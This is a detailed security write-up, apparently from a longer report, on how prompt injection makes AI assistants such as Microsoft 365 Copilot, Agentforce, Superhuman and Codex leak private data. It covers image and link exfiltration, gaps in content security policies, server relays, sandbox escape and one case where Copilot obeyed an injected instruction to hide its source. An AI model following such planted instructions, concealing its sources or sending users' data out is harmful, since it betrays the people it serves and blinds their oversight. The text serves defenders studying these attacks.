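The meaning of unfinished markdown can change as more text arrives. A pair of backticks, for example, marks the text between them as code, and a browser shows HTML inside code as text to read. Until the second backtick arrives, the first is just a character. Suppose the model writes a backtick, then an HTML image tag, then another backtick:

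1. The backtick and the image tag arrive. The application doesn't yet recognise them as code, so it creates a real image element.
2. The browser requests the picture, along with any data in its address.
3. The second backtick arrives. The application redraws the passage as code, and the image disappears.

The finished answer is harmless, but by then the browser has already sent the data. An application must therefore clean every partial version of an answer before the browser receives it. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, describes the same fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026, when a browser loaded an image before the application could turn it into code.

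Longer code blocks, which start with a line of three backticks, are less of a problem. GitLab noted when working on Duo's display that the markdown specification its converter follows treats an unfinished block as if it ended with the text received so far. The HTML inside the block therefore counts as code from the start.

The simplest way to avoid the timing problem is to wait for the complete answer, but users would see an empty window in the meantime. Sending the text in larger pieces would not solve the problem, because an address can still straddle two of them. Larger pieces can also be unpleasant to look at, as one developer found with anything over 100 characters at a time in a discussion on Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. An application could instead show ordinary words at once and hold back each image or link until its whole address has arrived and passed the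 check, a delay readers would hardly notice.

Cleaning also has to cover every notation. A model can produce the same image in markdown or raw HTML, and a rule that searches only for markdown images will miss the HTML version. Links have even more forms, and GitLab's test cases include markdown links, HTML links, full addresses in plain text, and addresses that begin with "www". The developers tested these inside and outside code blocks, and added stray backslashes and backticks to confuse the converter. Plain addresses matter because many applications automatically make them clickable, which would also undermine the strictest rule in the table.

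Images and links are easier to catch after the answer is converted to HTML, because every notation for them has then become one of a few page elements. The application can check the addresses in those elements before the browser displays them. GitLab put its link check at this point. An application can further reduce the work by refusing raw HTML from the model, since ordinary answers rarely need it.

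### Code editors, and reports that vendors declined

An assistant is often available in several programs, and each needs the restriction, as ChatGPT's unprotected phone and Mac apps had shown. GitHub and Microsoft split responsibility for Copilot Chat. GitHub handles security reports about the version on its website, but its bug bounty rules send reports about the VS Code extension to Microsoft, which maintains it. Switching off images on the website may therefore not have changed anything in VS Code.

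In October 2025 Checkmarx reported that what it called Microsoft Copilot Chat could leak data through image requests, and demonstrated this by having the assistant send a secret key from a developer's files to an outside server. The request went out even though no picture appeared in the chat, so a developer can't test whether images are blocked just by looking at the screen. Microsoft's reply refers to users trusting the code in their working environment, which suggests that the report concerned the VS Code extension. If so, the extension was requesting images again sixteen months after GitHub had confirmed its fix.

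Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix because it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. It argued that the attack required several actions outside the default settings, did not work reliably in every environment, and triggered warnings. It also expected users to review and trust the code they choose to run. The first three reasons may well justify a lower priority. The last is weaker because, according to Checkmarx, the instructions could come from an online article, and someone who asks an assistant to read an article has not chosen to run any code. Microsoft passed the report to its engineers to look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

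In a different report, Checkmarx warned Google about clickable links in Gemini. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and later explained that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx considered this acceptable as long as users know about the risk. Google has a reasonable case, since people encounter dangerous links across the web and an assistant without links is much less useful. But a misled assistant may include the contents of the reader's private files in a link, which doesn't happen with links in ordinary email.

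Google's handling of images in Antigravity, the code editor it released in November 2025, is harder to defend. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* recounts that Rehberger reported a data leak through images to Windsurf in May 2025 and reproduced it in Antigravity soon after the release. According to Willison, another researcher who reported the leak said Google had classed it as "intended behavior". Google then listed data theft among the product's known issues and said it was working on fixes.

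Google published Gemini's rule against external images five months before it released its Antigravity editor. In June 2026, Antigravity still displayed images in its chat. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a new data theft that used these images together with the editor's access to web pages and local secrets.

GitHub's bug bounty rules offer no reward for showing only that hidden text can influence Copilot's answers, because GitHub already knows about prompt injection. A report may qualify if it shows a concrete result, such as data from one project reaching someone without access to that project.

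GitLab gave Duo Chat a shared markdown converter so that its developers could fix display faults in one place rather than in each program. GitLab's VS Code extension also adopted it. The converter doesn't help when Duo's text ends up in a program that GitLab doesn't control.

### Messaging apps and email

Many people talk to AI agents through Slack or Telegram, where the messaging company decides how a message appears. These services fetch links automatically to generate previews, so an agent whose developer has removed images but kept links can still leak data without a click. A content security policy on the developer's own website does not prevent these leaks.

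PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, could leak data through link previews when people used it through Telegram with the default settings. Users can prevent this by turning off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration file. In Slack, the program that posts a message can request no previews by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false. Willison (2024) passed on this remedy from Rehberger in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do*. Without previews, readers still see the link, but without a title and thumbnail.

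Images in emails can also leak data. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened them, so blocking images in the agent's chat window would not have stopped the leak.

PromptArmor would like messaging companies to let developers turn off previews for a single chat or channel. Previews could then stay on in conversations between people and be off where an AI agent is posting.

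## Salesforce Agentforce and Superhuman: content security policy

GitLab's address check works only if the application's code finds every image in an answer, in any notation the model uses and even while the answer is still arriving. A content security policy (CSP) adds a later check in the browser, which applies the same rules to every image the page tries to load. Salesforce's business agent Agentforce and the email application Superhuman both had a CSP in 2025, but researchers sent private data out of each through a domain that its policy allowed.

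### How a browser applies the policy

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, maintains the CSP specification. Under the latest draft, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a web server sends the policy in the `Content-Security-Policy` header, a line of information that accompanies the page but isn't displayed on it. The header contains directives separated by semicolons. Each directive names a type of request and lists the sources allowed for it.

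When something on the page needs a file from a server, the browser goes through these steps.

1. It finds the directive for that type of request.
2. It compares the address with the sources listed there.
3. If the address matches a source, the browser sends the request. Otherwise it blocks the request, and nothing leaves the user's computer.
4. If the server replies with a redirect, the browser repeats the comparison for the new address.

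Because of step 4, an image whose address redirects elsewhere won't load unless the policy also allows the destination. This includes redirects like the bing.com links that got past ChatGPT's `url_safe`.

A source can be one domain, such as `example.com`, or all of its subdomains, written `*.example.com`. It can also be a single file. The keyword `'self'` stands for the page's own site, and `'none'` allows nothing. Five directives matter most for a chat application:

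- `img-src` covers images.
- `connect-src` covers requests made by scripts on the page.
- `frame-src` covers other pages embedded in the page, such as a map or a video player.
- `form-action` covers the addresses to which a form may send its contents.
- `default-src` applies to any type of file that has no directive of its own in the policy. It does not apply to forms, so a policy has to include `form-action` separately.

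Suppose Ana's email assistant runs at `chat.example` and its developer sends this policy:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self';
    img-src 'self' https://images.example;
    connect-src https://api.example;
    frame-src 'none';
    form-action 'self'
```

The company stores model-generated pictures at `images.example`, and the page's scripts send Ana's questions to `api.example`. The table shows what her browser would do with various requests.

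| Request | Directive that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A generated picture from `images.example` | `img-src` | Loads |
| The stranger's picture, `pictures.example/dot.png?day=tuesday` | `img-src` | Blocked |
| A font from `chat.example` | `default-src` | Loads |
| A script sends Ana's question to `api.example` | `connect-src` | Allowed |
| A script sends her mail to `pictures.example` | `connect-src` | Blocked |
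| A video player from another site | `frame-src` | Blocked |
| A form in the answer that submits to `pictures.example` | `form-action` | Blocked |
| Ana clicks a link to `pictures.example/?day=tuesday` | None | Opens |
| The company's server fetches a page from `pictures.example` | None | Not covered |

Under a strict content security policy, the browser blocks images from unapproved domains whether the model wrote them in markdown or HTML. It also blocks images that appear only briefly while the answer is streaming, so such a policy would have protected against GitLab Duo's timing flaw.

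If the developer wrote `img-src *`, which allows images from anywhere, the stranger's picture would load no matter how strict the other directives were. Leaving out `default-src` also leaves a gap, because a browser can fetch a page in advance and no other directive covers that request. W3C therefore warns that a policy without `default-src` cannot prevent exfiltration, even if it bans all images, scripts and fonts.

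In December 2025, Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, had no image policy by default. Anyone who installed it had to add one or rely on the application to remove dangerous images.

The rule for scripts matters more when a model writes programs as well as text. Claude can build small web applications, called Artifacts, inside a conversation. Willison explains that a CSP restricts which outside services these applications can contact, so a program written by a misled model cannot simply send the user's data to any server.

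### What the policy leaves uncovered

None of the five directives restricts which pages a user can open by clicking a link. `form-action` applies only when the user submits a form. A CSP would therefore not have stopped users from following the false "Sign In" link in Amazon Q.

A CSP also has no effect on requests that a company's servers make, such as those of ChatGPT's Deep Research. For example, according to Salesforce's documentation, an administrator who allows an outside address for web pages has to set up access separately for Apex, the code that runs on Salesforce's servers. Salesforce also warns that some browsers do not enforce CSP. Phone and desktop apps that display answers without a browser may not enforce it either.

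W3C describes CSP as a second layer, "not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content. In an AI application, the first layer is the application's own cleaning, which can remove a deceptive link that a CSP would let the user follow. The CSP can then block an image that the cleaning missed because of unusual notation. But the browser checks only the image's source, so a CSP doesn't block an image from an allowed source even if the rest of its address contains somebody's medical history.

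### Agentforce and the expired domain

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Agentforce adds AI agents that read these records, answer employees' questions and draft messages. Another Salesforce feature, Web-to-Lead, lets a company put a form on its public website for people interested in its products. Each submission becomes a "lead", or possible sale, in the company's records, so anyone who fills in the form can write text that an agent may read later.

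On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma Security reported an attack through this form. Noma's researchers put their instructions in the description field, which accepts 42,000 characters, whereas the name, company and email fields accept 40 or 80. Then, posing as an employee, they asked Agentforce to look at the new lead and draft a reply. The agent also looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image.

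Salesforce's CSP should have blocked that image. Nytro's *ForcedLeak* (2025), a forum copy of Noma's report, reproduces the list of allowed image sources that the researchers found. The list had 22 domain entries, including twelve for Slack, which Salesforce owns. Another entry was `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers bought it for $5 and received the email addresses on their own server. A browser checks only the domain's name against the list, so a domain stays trusted when its owner changes.

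Noma called this discovery essential to the attack, but an attacker could probably have succeeded without finding an expired domain. The list also included `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that anyone can rent from Amazon, much like the Azure storage that ChatGPT had allowed. Another entry, `*.vf.force.com`, was redundant because `*.force.com` already covered it. Both entries suggest that Salesforce had added to the list over the years without reviewing all of it.

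Salesforce re-registered the expired domain and, according to Willison, audited and corrected its CSP. It also added a separate check to the application. From 8 September 2025, Agentforce and Salesforce's Einstein AI features could use an outside address only if it was on a list called Trusted URLs. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying this would stop a prompt injection from producing or calling malicious links.

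According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Agentforce's web chat replaces every address that is not on the allowlist with `[URL_REDACTED]` before showing the answer. The check covers images, links, and addresses inside HTML or style rules. It therefore covers clicked links, which a CSP does not block, and it would also block the outside content that a fake login screen needs. Amazon Q's "[URL not displayed]" was similar, but Salesforce lets each customer make exceptions.

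TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that a Trusted URLs entry applies throughout the customer's Salesforce system, not just to the agent. For each entry, the administrator chooses which CSP directives should include it. The list therefore supplies both the application's check and part of the browser's policy, so a bad entry can weaken both.

In older versions of Salesforce's programming interface (50 to 58), an entry with no directive selected allowed images by default, according to Salesforce's documentation, so an administrator could have permitted images from a domain without meaning to. Salesforce also adds addresses to the policy that do not come from the customer's list, so an administrator who reviewed that list carefully would probably still not have found the expired domain.

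The Trusted URLs check removes addresses from the chat window, so it cannot stop an agent from sending data out by email. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* refers to an attack called PipeLeak, in which agents that customers had configured themselves sent data out this way. PromptArmor recommends other defences for an agent's tools, such as asking a person to approve the action.

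### Superhuman and the form that saved emails

The attack on Superhuman began when a user asked the application's assistant to summarise recent mail, as Ana did. One of the messages contained hidden instructions. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the user did not have to open that message, because the assistant read it while searching the inbox.

Superhuman's CSP blocked images from unknown domains but allowed them from `docs.google.com`. That domain hosts Google Forms as well as documents, and anyone can create a form and collect the answers.

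Loading an image normally only fetches data, and websites use a different type of request to save it. But if a Google Forms link contains an answer in its address, Google Forms saves the answer as soon as a browser requests the link, so that a person can respond with one click. PromptArmor's instructions made the assistant write such a link, fill it with the contents of the user's emails, and present it as an image.

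The user's browser then requested the supposed image from `docs.google.com`, which the policy allowed, and Google saved the emails as an answer to PromptArmor's form. This worked even though the form returned no picture. PromptArmor did not need Google's request logs to read the emails, because Google shows the answers to whoever created the form.

In one test, PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails from a single response by the assistant. In another, it obtained parts of more than 40 emails. The emails included financial, legal and medical information. An attacker who has to spell out data one letter at a time, as in the attacks on ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot Chat, would need thousands of requests to get the same amount of text.

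PromptArmor also found an attack that did not involve the CSP. Superhuman's assistant could open any web address to answer questions, so it could leak data in the same way as ChatGPT's Deep Research. An attack on the company's newer product, Superhuman Go, did not need the Google form, because the product displayed images from an attacker's domain. Superhuman Go could also read the web page the user was visiting and search connected services such as Gmail, so untrusted text and private data could easily end up in the same context.

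Superhuman responded quickly. PromptArmor sent its report on the night of Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday. It released a first fix on Tuesday and extended the fixes to other parts of its products on 18 December. It fixed further issues on 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published. PromptArmor does not describe the fixes, so it is unclear whether Superhuman removed `docs.google.com` from the policy or stopped displaying such images in some other way.

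A few months later, the same Google Forms attack worked on Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office tasks. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the attack, which PromptArmor reported in April 2026 and OpenAI has since fixed. The account does not mention a CSP. But a form address containing somebody's emails would have failed OpenAI's check on whole addresses, so Codex presumably did not apply that check to images, the kind of omission Rehberger had warned about.

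### Why an allowed domain can be unsafe

The Google Bard leak of 2023 was an early case of the same weakness. Bard had recently gained access to users' personal documents, and an attacker could share a Google Doc with instructions that made Bard put earlier data from the conversation in an image address. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that Google's CSP allowed images from all of `*.google.com`, including `script.google.com`, where the researchers ran the program that collected the data. Google fixed the reported problem but did not explain how.

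Writer's content security policy allowed all of Amazon's `*.cloudfront.net`. On 5 December 2023, the company told the researchers that it did not consider their report a security issue, but the leak seemed to be closed by 18 December.

An allowed domain is therefore only as safe as the least safe thing hosted on it. The developer has to check whether an outsider can receive data there by running a program, renting storage, creating a form or buying the domain after it expires. A service that forwards requests can be just as dangerous, as GitHub's image proxy was. A Microsoft Teams domain created a similar gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Lists that restrict an agent's own web traffic have the same problem, which Willison points out in Claude Cowork.

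Web developers already knew of this problem with scripts. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Lukas Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google searched about 100 billion web pages and found 26,011 different policies. Of the 15 domains these policies most often allowed for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to bypass the policy. About 76% of the policies had script lists that attackers could bypass in this way.

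The study is old, and its figures do not measure how many image lists are unsafe. Running a script requires a trusted domain that supplies suitable code, while stealing data through an image requires one that records or forwards a request. But the developers made the same mistake in both cases by trusting whole domains for the sake of a few files. W3C's 2026 draft still describes such lists as hard to get right, especially for large services that host files for many customers.

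For scripts, the draft offers a better method than allow-lists. Each time the server sends the page, it creates a random value, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and on each script that should run. The browser rejects scripts without the nonce, so an attacker who cannot guess it cannot add a script, whatever domain the script comes from. For images, the standard has the browser compare the address with the list and ignore any nonce, so developers of chat applications cannot use nonces to avoid the weaknesses of allow-lists.

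Developers can still narrow the list of allowed domains. The safest entry is a domain that serves only the company's own images and neither accepts public uploads nor forwards requests. If an application needs images from a larger site, the developer can allow a particular folder instead of the whole domain. Superhuman could have allowed the documents folder on `docs.google.com` but not the forms folder.

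An attacker can still get around a restriction to a folder if any other allowed domain will redirect to an address of the attacker's choice. When an image request reaches an address through a redirect, the browser checks the domain but ignores the folder. W3C chose this rule because websites could otherwise use CSP to learn where other sites redirect their visitors.

### Broken pages and requests for exceptions

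A strict image policy also blocks harmless pictures. If Ana's assistant summarises a newsletter, her browser will not show the newsletter's photographs unless the application copies them to an allowed domain. The browser will also block maps, videos and other embedded pages if the policy has no entry for them.

Small differences in an address can block content. Microsoft gives an example from the help articles that companies write in its customer service software. If the list contains `https://www.contoso.com`, an embedded page from `https://contoso.com` produces an error because the "www" is missing. Salesforce's check had comparable effects. TechNadu listed links to outside documentation and pictures from other domains among the features that could stop working in September 2025. Administrators had to find and add every outside address their agents needed.

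Each time something fails to load, administrators are under pressure to add an exception. Squivr's *How to Set Up Trusted URLs in Salesforce*, a help page from a company that makes a Salesforce add-on, tells customers to add an address if an embedded application does not load or the browser reports a CSP error. The advice is reasonable, since the add-on can't work otherwise, but few customers will investigate what else the domain hosts. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` saves repeated work but allows every subdomain. PromptArmor advises against wildcards for sites that host content from the public, and recommends not allowing images from a trusted URL unless the agent needs to show them.

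A risky exception can look natural, even in Salesforce's own instructions. *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains how to connect outside sources such as Google Drive to one of the company's assistants. Its example address is `https://docs.google.com`, the domain through which Superhuman leaked emails. A customer who follows the example allows the assistant to show links to Google Forms as well as to documents. The directives selected for the entry would determine whether a form address could also load as an image.

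W3C provides a trial mode that helps developers find some of these problems before they affect users. With the header `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, the browser lets every request through but reports those that the policy would have blocked. A developer can collect the reports for a few weeks, correct the list and then enforce it. Reports remain useful afterwards, because a blocked request to an unknown server may be a sign of an attack. They need careful handling because they include the part of the address after the question mark. In Ana's case, the developer's error records would contain the word "tuesday".

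Developers could also let users make their own exceptions. In a 2026 experiment, Willison built a page that detects when the CSP has blocked a script's request and shows the domain in a prompt where the user can add it to the allowlist. The developer then doesn't have to predict every site that people will need. But the user has to judge the request largely by the domain name, and most people would see no reason to refuse `docs.google.com`.

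## Microsoft 365 Copilot: several restrictions at once

Developers can combine several restrictions so that an attack has to get past all of them. Microsoft did this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. By early 2025 Copilot had a filter for prompt injections, rules that removed outside links and images from answers, and a content security policy in the browser. Researchers got private data past the whole set in January 2025 and past later versions of it in 2026.

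### The layers in early 2025

When an employee asks Copilot a question about the company's business, it searches the emails, files, Teams chats and SharePoint sites (shared document sites) that the employee can open. It then adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send employees emails that Copilot will search. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025).

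By design, Copilot processed private data together with text written by strangers. Microsoft tried to keep injected instructions from reaching the model and, if that failed, to keep the data from leaving.

| Layer | When it acts | What it was meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Before the model reads a retrieved text | Emails and documents with instructions aimed at an AI assistant |
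| Link removal | Before the user sees the answer | Links to outside sites, which can carry data when someone clicks them |
| Image removal | Before the user sees the answer | Outside images, which a browser loads without a click |
| Content security policy | When the browser is about to load an image | Outside images that the earlier layers had missed |

In Ana's case, the classifier could have rejected the stranger's email before the model read it. Image removal could have deleted the one-pixel picture from the summary, and the browser could have blocked the request for it. Copilot also cited its sources, so Ana might have noticed that an answer about her appointments drew on the stranger's email.

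The classifier judges wording, whereas the other three layers are fixed rules, which cover only the cases their programmers thought of.

### EchoLeak: how each layer gave way

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported an attack on Copilot that it named EchoLeak. The flaw it exploited has the public identifier CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers got past each layer of protection in turn.

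The classifier let through the researchers' email, which was worded as a request to the employee who received it and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but better examples would probably be of limited help, because office mail is full of genuine requests to find, copy and pass on information.

Copilot then had to retrieve a passage from the email. Many retrieval systems split long texts into pieces and choose the pieces closest in meaning to the user's question. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different office topic, such as parental leave or training new staff, and repeated the instructions in every section. The employee never had to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot about a topic that one of the sections appeared to cover.

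**Link and image removal.** Microsoft's filter recognised the usual form of Markdown link, which puts the address directly after the link's text. It missed the reference style, in which the text carries a short label and the address is on a separate line, as in a footnote. The filter had the same gap for images. GitLab's developers avoided this kind of mistake by checking links after converting the answer to HTML.

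**The content security policy.** Copilot could now display an image from any address, but the browser still blocked images from domains that the policy did not list. The policy that Ravia reproduces has 43 entries for images, 14 of which are repeats. Bing Chat's policy allowed four domains in 2023. Copilot's list covered pictures and icons from many Microsoft products, and the researchers searched it for a service that would forward a request.

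The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, which can fetch an outside page to embed it. This route worked only if the victim logged in and accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service that fetches outside content for previews required neither step. Requests to this service include the address of the content to fetch. The browser asked Teams for an image, which the content security policy permitted, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server at an address containing the employee's data.

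A browser also checks redirects against the policy, but here it made only one request, to Teams. Microsoft's own server made the second request instead of redirecting the browser, so the browser had no way to detect it.

**Named sources.** The email contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot followed the instruction, so the answer the employee saw did not refer to the stranger's email.

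Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, although the image leaks of 2023 also needed no click. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. Ravia bases the claim on a narrower difference from earlier attacks, in which either the user had pointed the assistant at a malicious page or file, or the attacker could get only certain data. With EchoLeak, the attacker's email sat in the inbox until the user asked an ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve it. The attacker could then get anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and every file Copilot had retrieved for it.

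### Repairing the cause or the instance

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral date the first fixes to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. According to Ravia, administrators could not have prevented the attack with any setting before the fix.

Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. Microsoft began to strip reference-style links and embedded images from external mail. This closes the gap the researchers had used. It does less about the general problem, because an email can describe an image address in ordinary words and the model can then write that address in its answer.

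Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. This addresses the cause much more directly. If Copilot excludes outside messages when it answers a question about internal files, instructions injected in them don't reach the model, whatever their wording or notation. But Copilot may also miss useful information, as Reddy and Gujral acknowledge. A sales team that uses Copilot mainly to keep track of customers' emails could hardly exclude those emails.

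Both EchoLeak accounts attribute the underlying fault to mixing trusted and untrusted text. Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where outside instructions make a model use internal data without the user's consent. For example, an email from a stranger should not determine what Copilot does with the company's contracts. Aim Security sold a product for detecting such cases, but the idea does not depend on the product.

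Reddy and Gujral propose separating outside text from internal documents, for example by putting it between special markers and instructing the model to ignore any commands there. They argue that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Markers alone would not provide one, since the model may still follow commands in the marked text. A program that keeps outside email from reaching the model doesn't rely on the model to ignore those commands.

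### SearchLeak: a late cleaning step and a helpful search engine

A year later, the security company Varonis combined three other faults in the business version of Copilot's search page. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) starts with how the page handles links. Like many search engines, it accepts a question as part of its web address, so a link can open the page with the question filled in. Copilot ran that text immediately, as if the user had typed it.

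An attacker could therefore put the instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When an employee clicked it, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and wrote an email's subject line into an image's URL. Subject lines are short, but many services put login codes in them. Other instructions could have targeted calendar entries or documents.

The defences failed as follows.

1. The instructions arrived as the user's own request. A filter for injections in retrieved mail would have had nothing suspicious to find in the mailbox.
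2. Microsoft neutralised HTML in an answer by turning it into a code block, which displays it as text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser had already requested the image by then, as it had with GitLab Duo's unfinished answers.
3. The content security policy allowed Bing. Bing offers a search by picture, for which a user supplies the address of an image and Bing's server fetches it. That server carried the email's title to the attacker.

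Taler points out that the attack needed all three faults, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it. But some repairs would be much more useful than others. Blocking this one Bing function would leave every other forwarding service on the list available. Cleaning each partial answer before displaying it would stop all images that depend on the delay, whichever service they use. Requiring the user to press a key before Copilot runs a question from a link would stop links from starting a search on their own, but would not stop instructions in emails.

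Taler recommends sanitizing output when it is displayed and checking the content security policy for any domain that fetches user-supplied URLs. He also advises people to inspect links before clicking, but that helps little here because the link led to Microsoft's real site, and such links normally contain long strings of characters.

#### Why the severity scores differ

News reports gave SearchLeak severity scores ranging from medium to the maximum. Security organisations commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how an attack works and what damage it can do. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the public record, confirms that Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 and lists user interaction as a requirement. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, assuming that no interaction was needed, according to Expert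 Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026).

Microsoft's figure fits the attack better because the victim has to click. Taler reports that Microsoft also gave the flaw its highest severity rating, "critical", which is compatible with that figure because the rating is separate from the CVSS score. TechRadar reported "10/10 critical", probably by merging the two.

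EchoLeak, which needed no click, has a CVSS score of 9.3 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The difference between 6.5 and 9.3 is weak evidence of how hard it was to get past Copilot's defences, because a CVSS score describes only the finished attack. Researchers may need months to find an attack that then works on the first attempt.

#### Two attacks on the consumer version

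According to The Next Web, Varonis had used the same kind of link in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer product Copilot Personal. Varonis reported the attack in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*, from Expert Insights, explains that CoSnitch could also use a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's lasting memory, where they remained active in later sessions. Varonis found CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026.

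### Allowed services that fetch outside addresses

These attackers used Teams and Bing the way Omer Mayraz had used GitHub's image proxy. Each service belongs to a reputable company, appears on an allow-list for good reasons, and requests outside addresses for anyone who asks. Security specialists call the general fault server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request the attacker chose. The attacker usually wants to reach machines inside a company's network, but the Copilot attackers wanted the server to contact an outside address, because the address itself contained the stolen data.

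A list of trusted domains doesn't prevent this, because the browser checks only the server it contacts, not any server that one contacts in turn. Suppose Ana's assistant allows images from `search.example`, a search engine that can fetch any picture. The stranger's image then has an address on `search.example` that contains the address of `pictures.example` and the word "tuesday". Her browser allows the request because `search.example` is on the list.

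Microsoft could not simply switch such services off, because people use Bing to find out where a photograph comes from and Teams previews to see where a link leads. But a developer can make the services harder to misuse in several ways.

The simplest defence is to keep unneeded subdomains off the allowlist. Copilot's content security policy allowed every subdomain of `bing.com` and `teams.microsoft.com`, although an answer presumably needs images from only a few of them.

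A service can also fetch only addresses that the company's own software has signed, as GitHub's proxy does. If Teams had required signatures, a model could not have written an employee's data into an address and had Teams fetch it. Mayraz got around GitHub's signatures, but could extract data only one letter at a time.

Some services don't need to respond when a browser loads them as images. A page cannot attach extra information, such as a secret code, to the request that loads an image. If a picture search required a code that only its own page had, people could still use it from that page, but an image in a Copilot answer could not trigger it. A service that supplies preview pictures has to load as an image, so a signature makes more sense there.

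All of this requires somebody to know what each listed service can do. The Bing entry was already in the policy that Ravia published in June 2025, alongside the Teams entry that EchoLeak had used. Checking the list for other services that fetch outside addresses might have uncovered the Bing function a year before SearchLeak became public. But the Copilot team may not know every function of Bing, and a Bing developer adding one has little reason to think about Copilot's list.

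### ReLeak: three new ways out

Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), presented on 3 December 2026, describes the team's next three zero-click attacks on Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the employee did not open. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer an ordinary work question, the model followed the instructions in it.

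The attacks differed in how they sent the data out. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date of each fix.

| Route | What sent the data out | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A Bing server, after the browser had requested an image from Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| Created file | Microsoft's background processing of a document that Copilot had saved | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
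| Code | A program that Copilot ran in its sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to patch the sandbox and twelve to sixteen weeks to patch the image route.

Cato reported the image route less than three months after Microsoft published its record of the SearchLeak flaw. Like SearchLeak, the attack used Bing as a relay, but it didn't require the employee to click a link. The earlier repair had stopped one attack without preventing the use of Bing as a relay. Either Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak at another point and left Bing's forwarding alone, or it had closed one Bing function and the researchers found a second.

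The second route avoided the chat window. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the employee's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. The researchers got it to save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background and contacted that address. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

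Neither cleaning the answers nor the browser's policy could affect this request, because the link was in a document and a server fetched it. The delay also makes the theft harder to notice. An employee who reads all of Copilot's answer sees nothing wrong, and an investigator has to connect a request from a file service with a chat that ended several minutes earlier.

The third route went through the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run Python programs to analyse data or draw charts. These programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach. Antipov points out that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. When that holds, a program written by a misled model has no connection to send data over. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data to an outside server without an image or a relay.

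The published CVSS score for the sandbox flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a revision. The records for the other two flaws were still incomplete when Cato published, so their scores could not be publicly confirmed. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but Cato has not confirmed that they had the sandbox flaw.

### Microsoft's statements about the flaws

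Microsoft classifies SearchLeak as command injection. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of 4 June, attributes it to "improper neutralization of special elements used in a command". The entry for EchoLeak uses the same category. The category comes from older software, where characters such as a quotation mark or a semicolon can turn data into a command, and a programmer can neutralise them.

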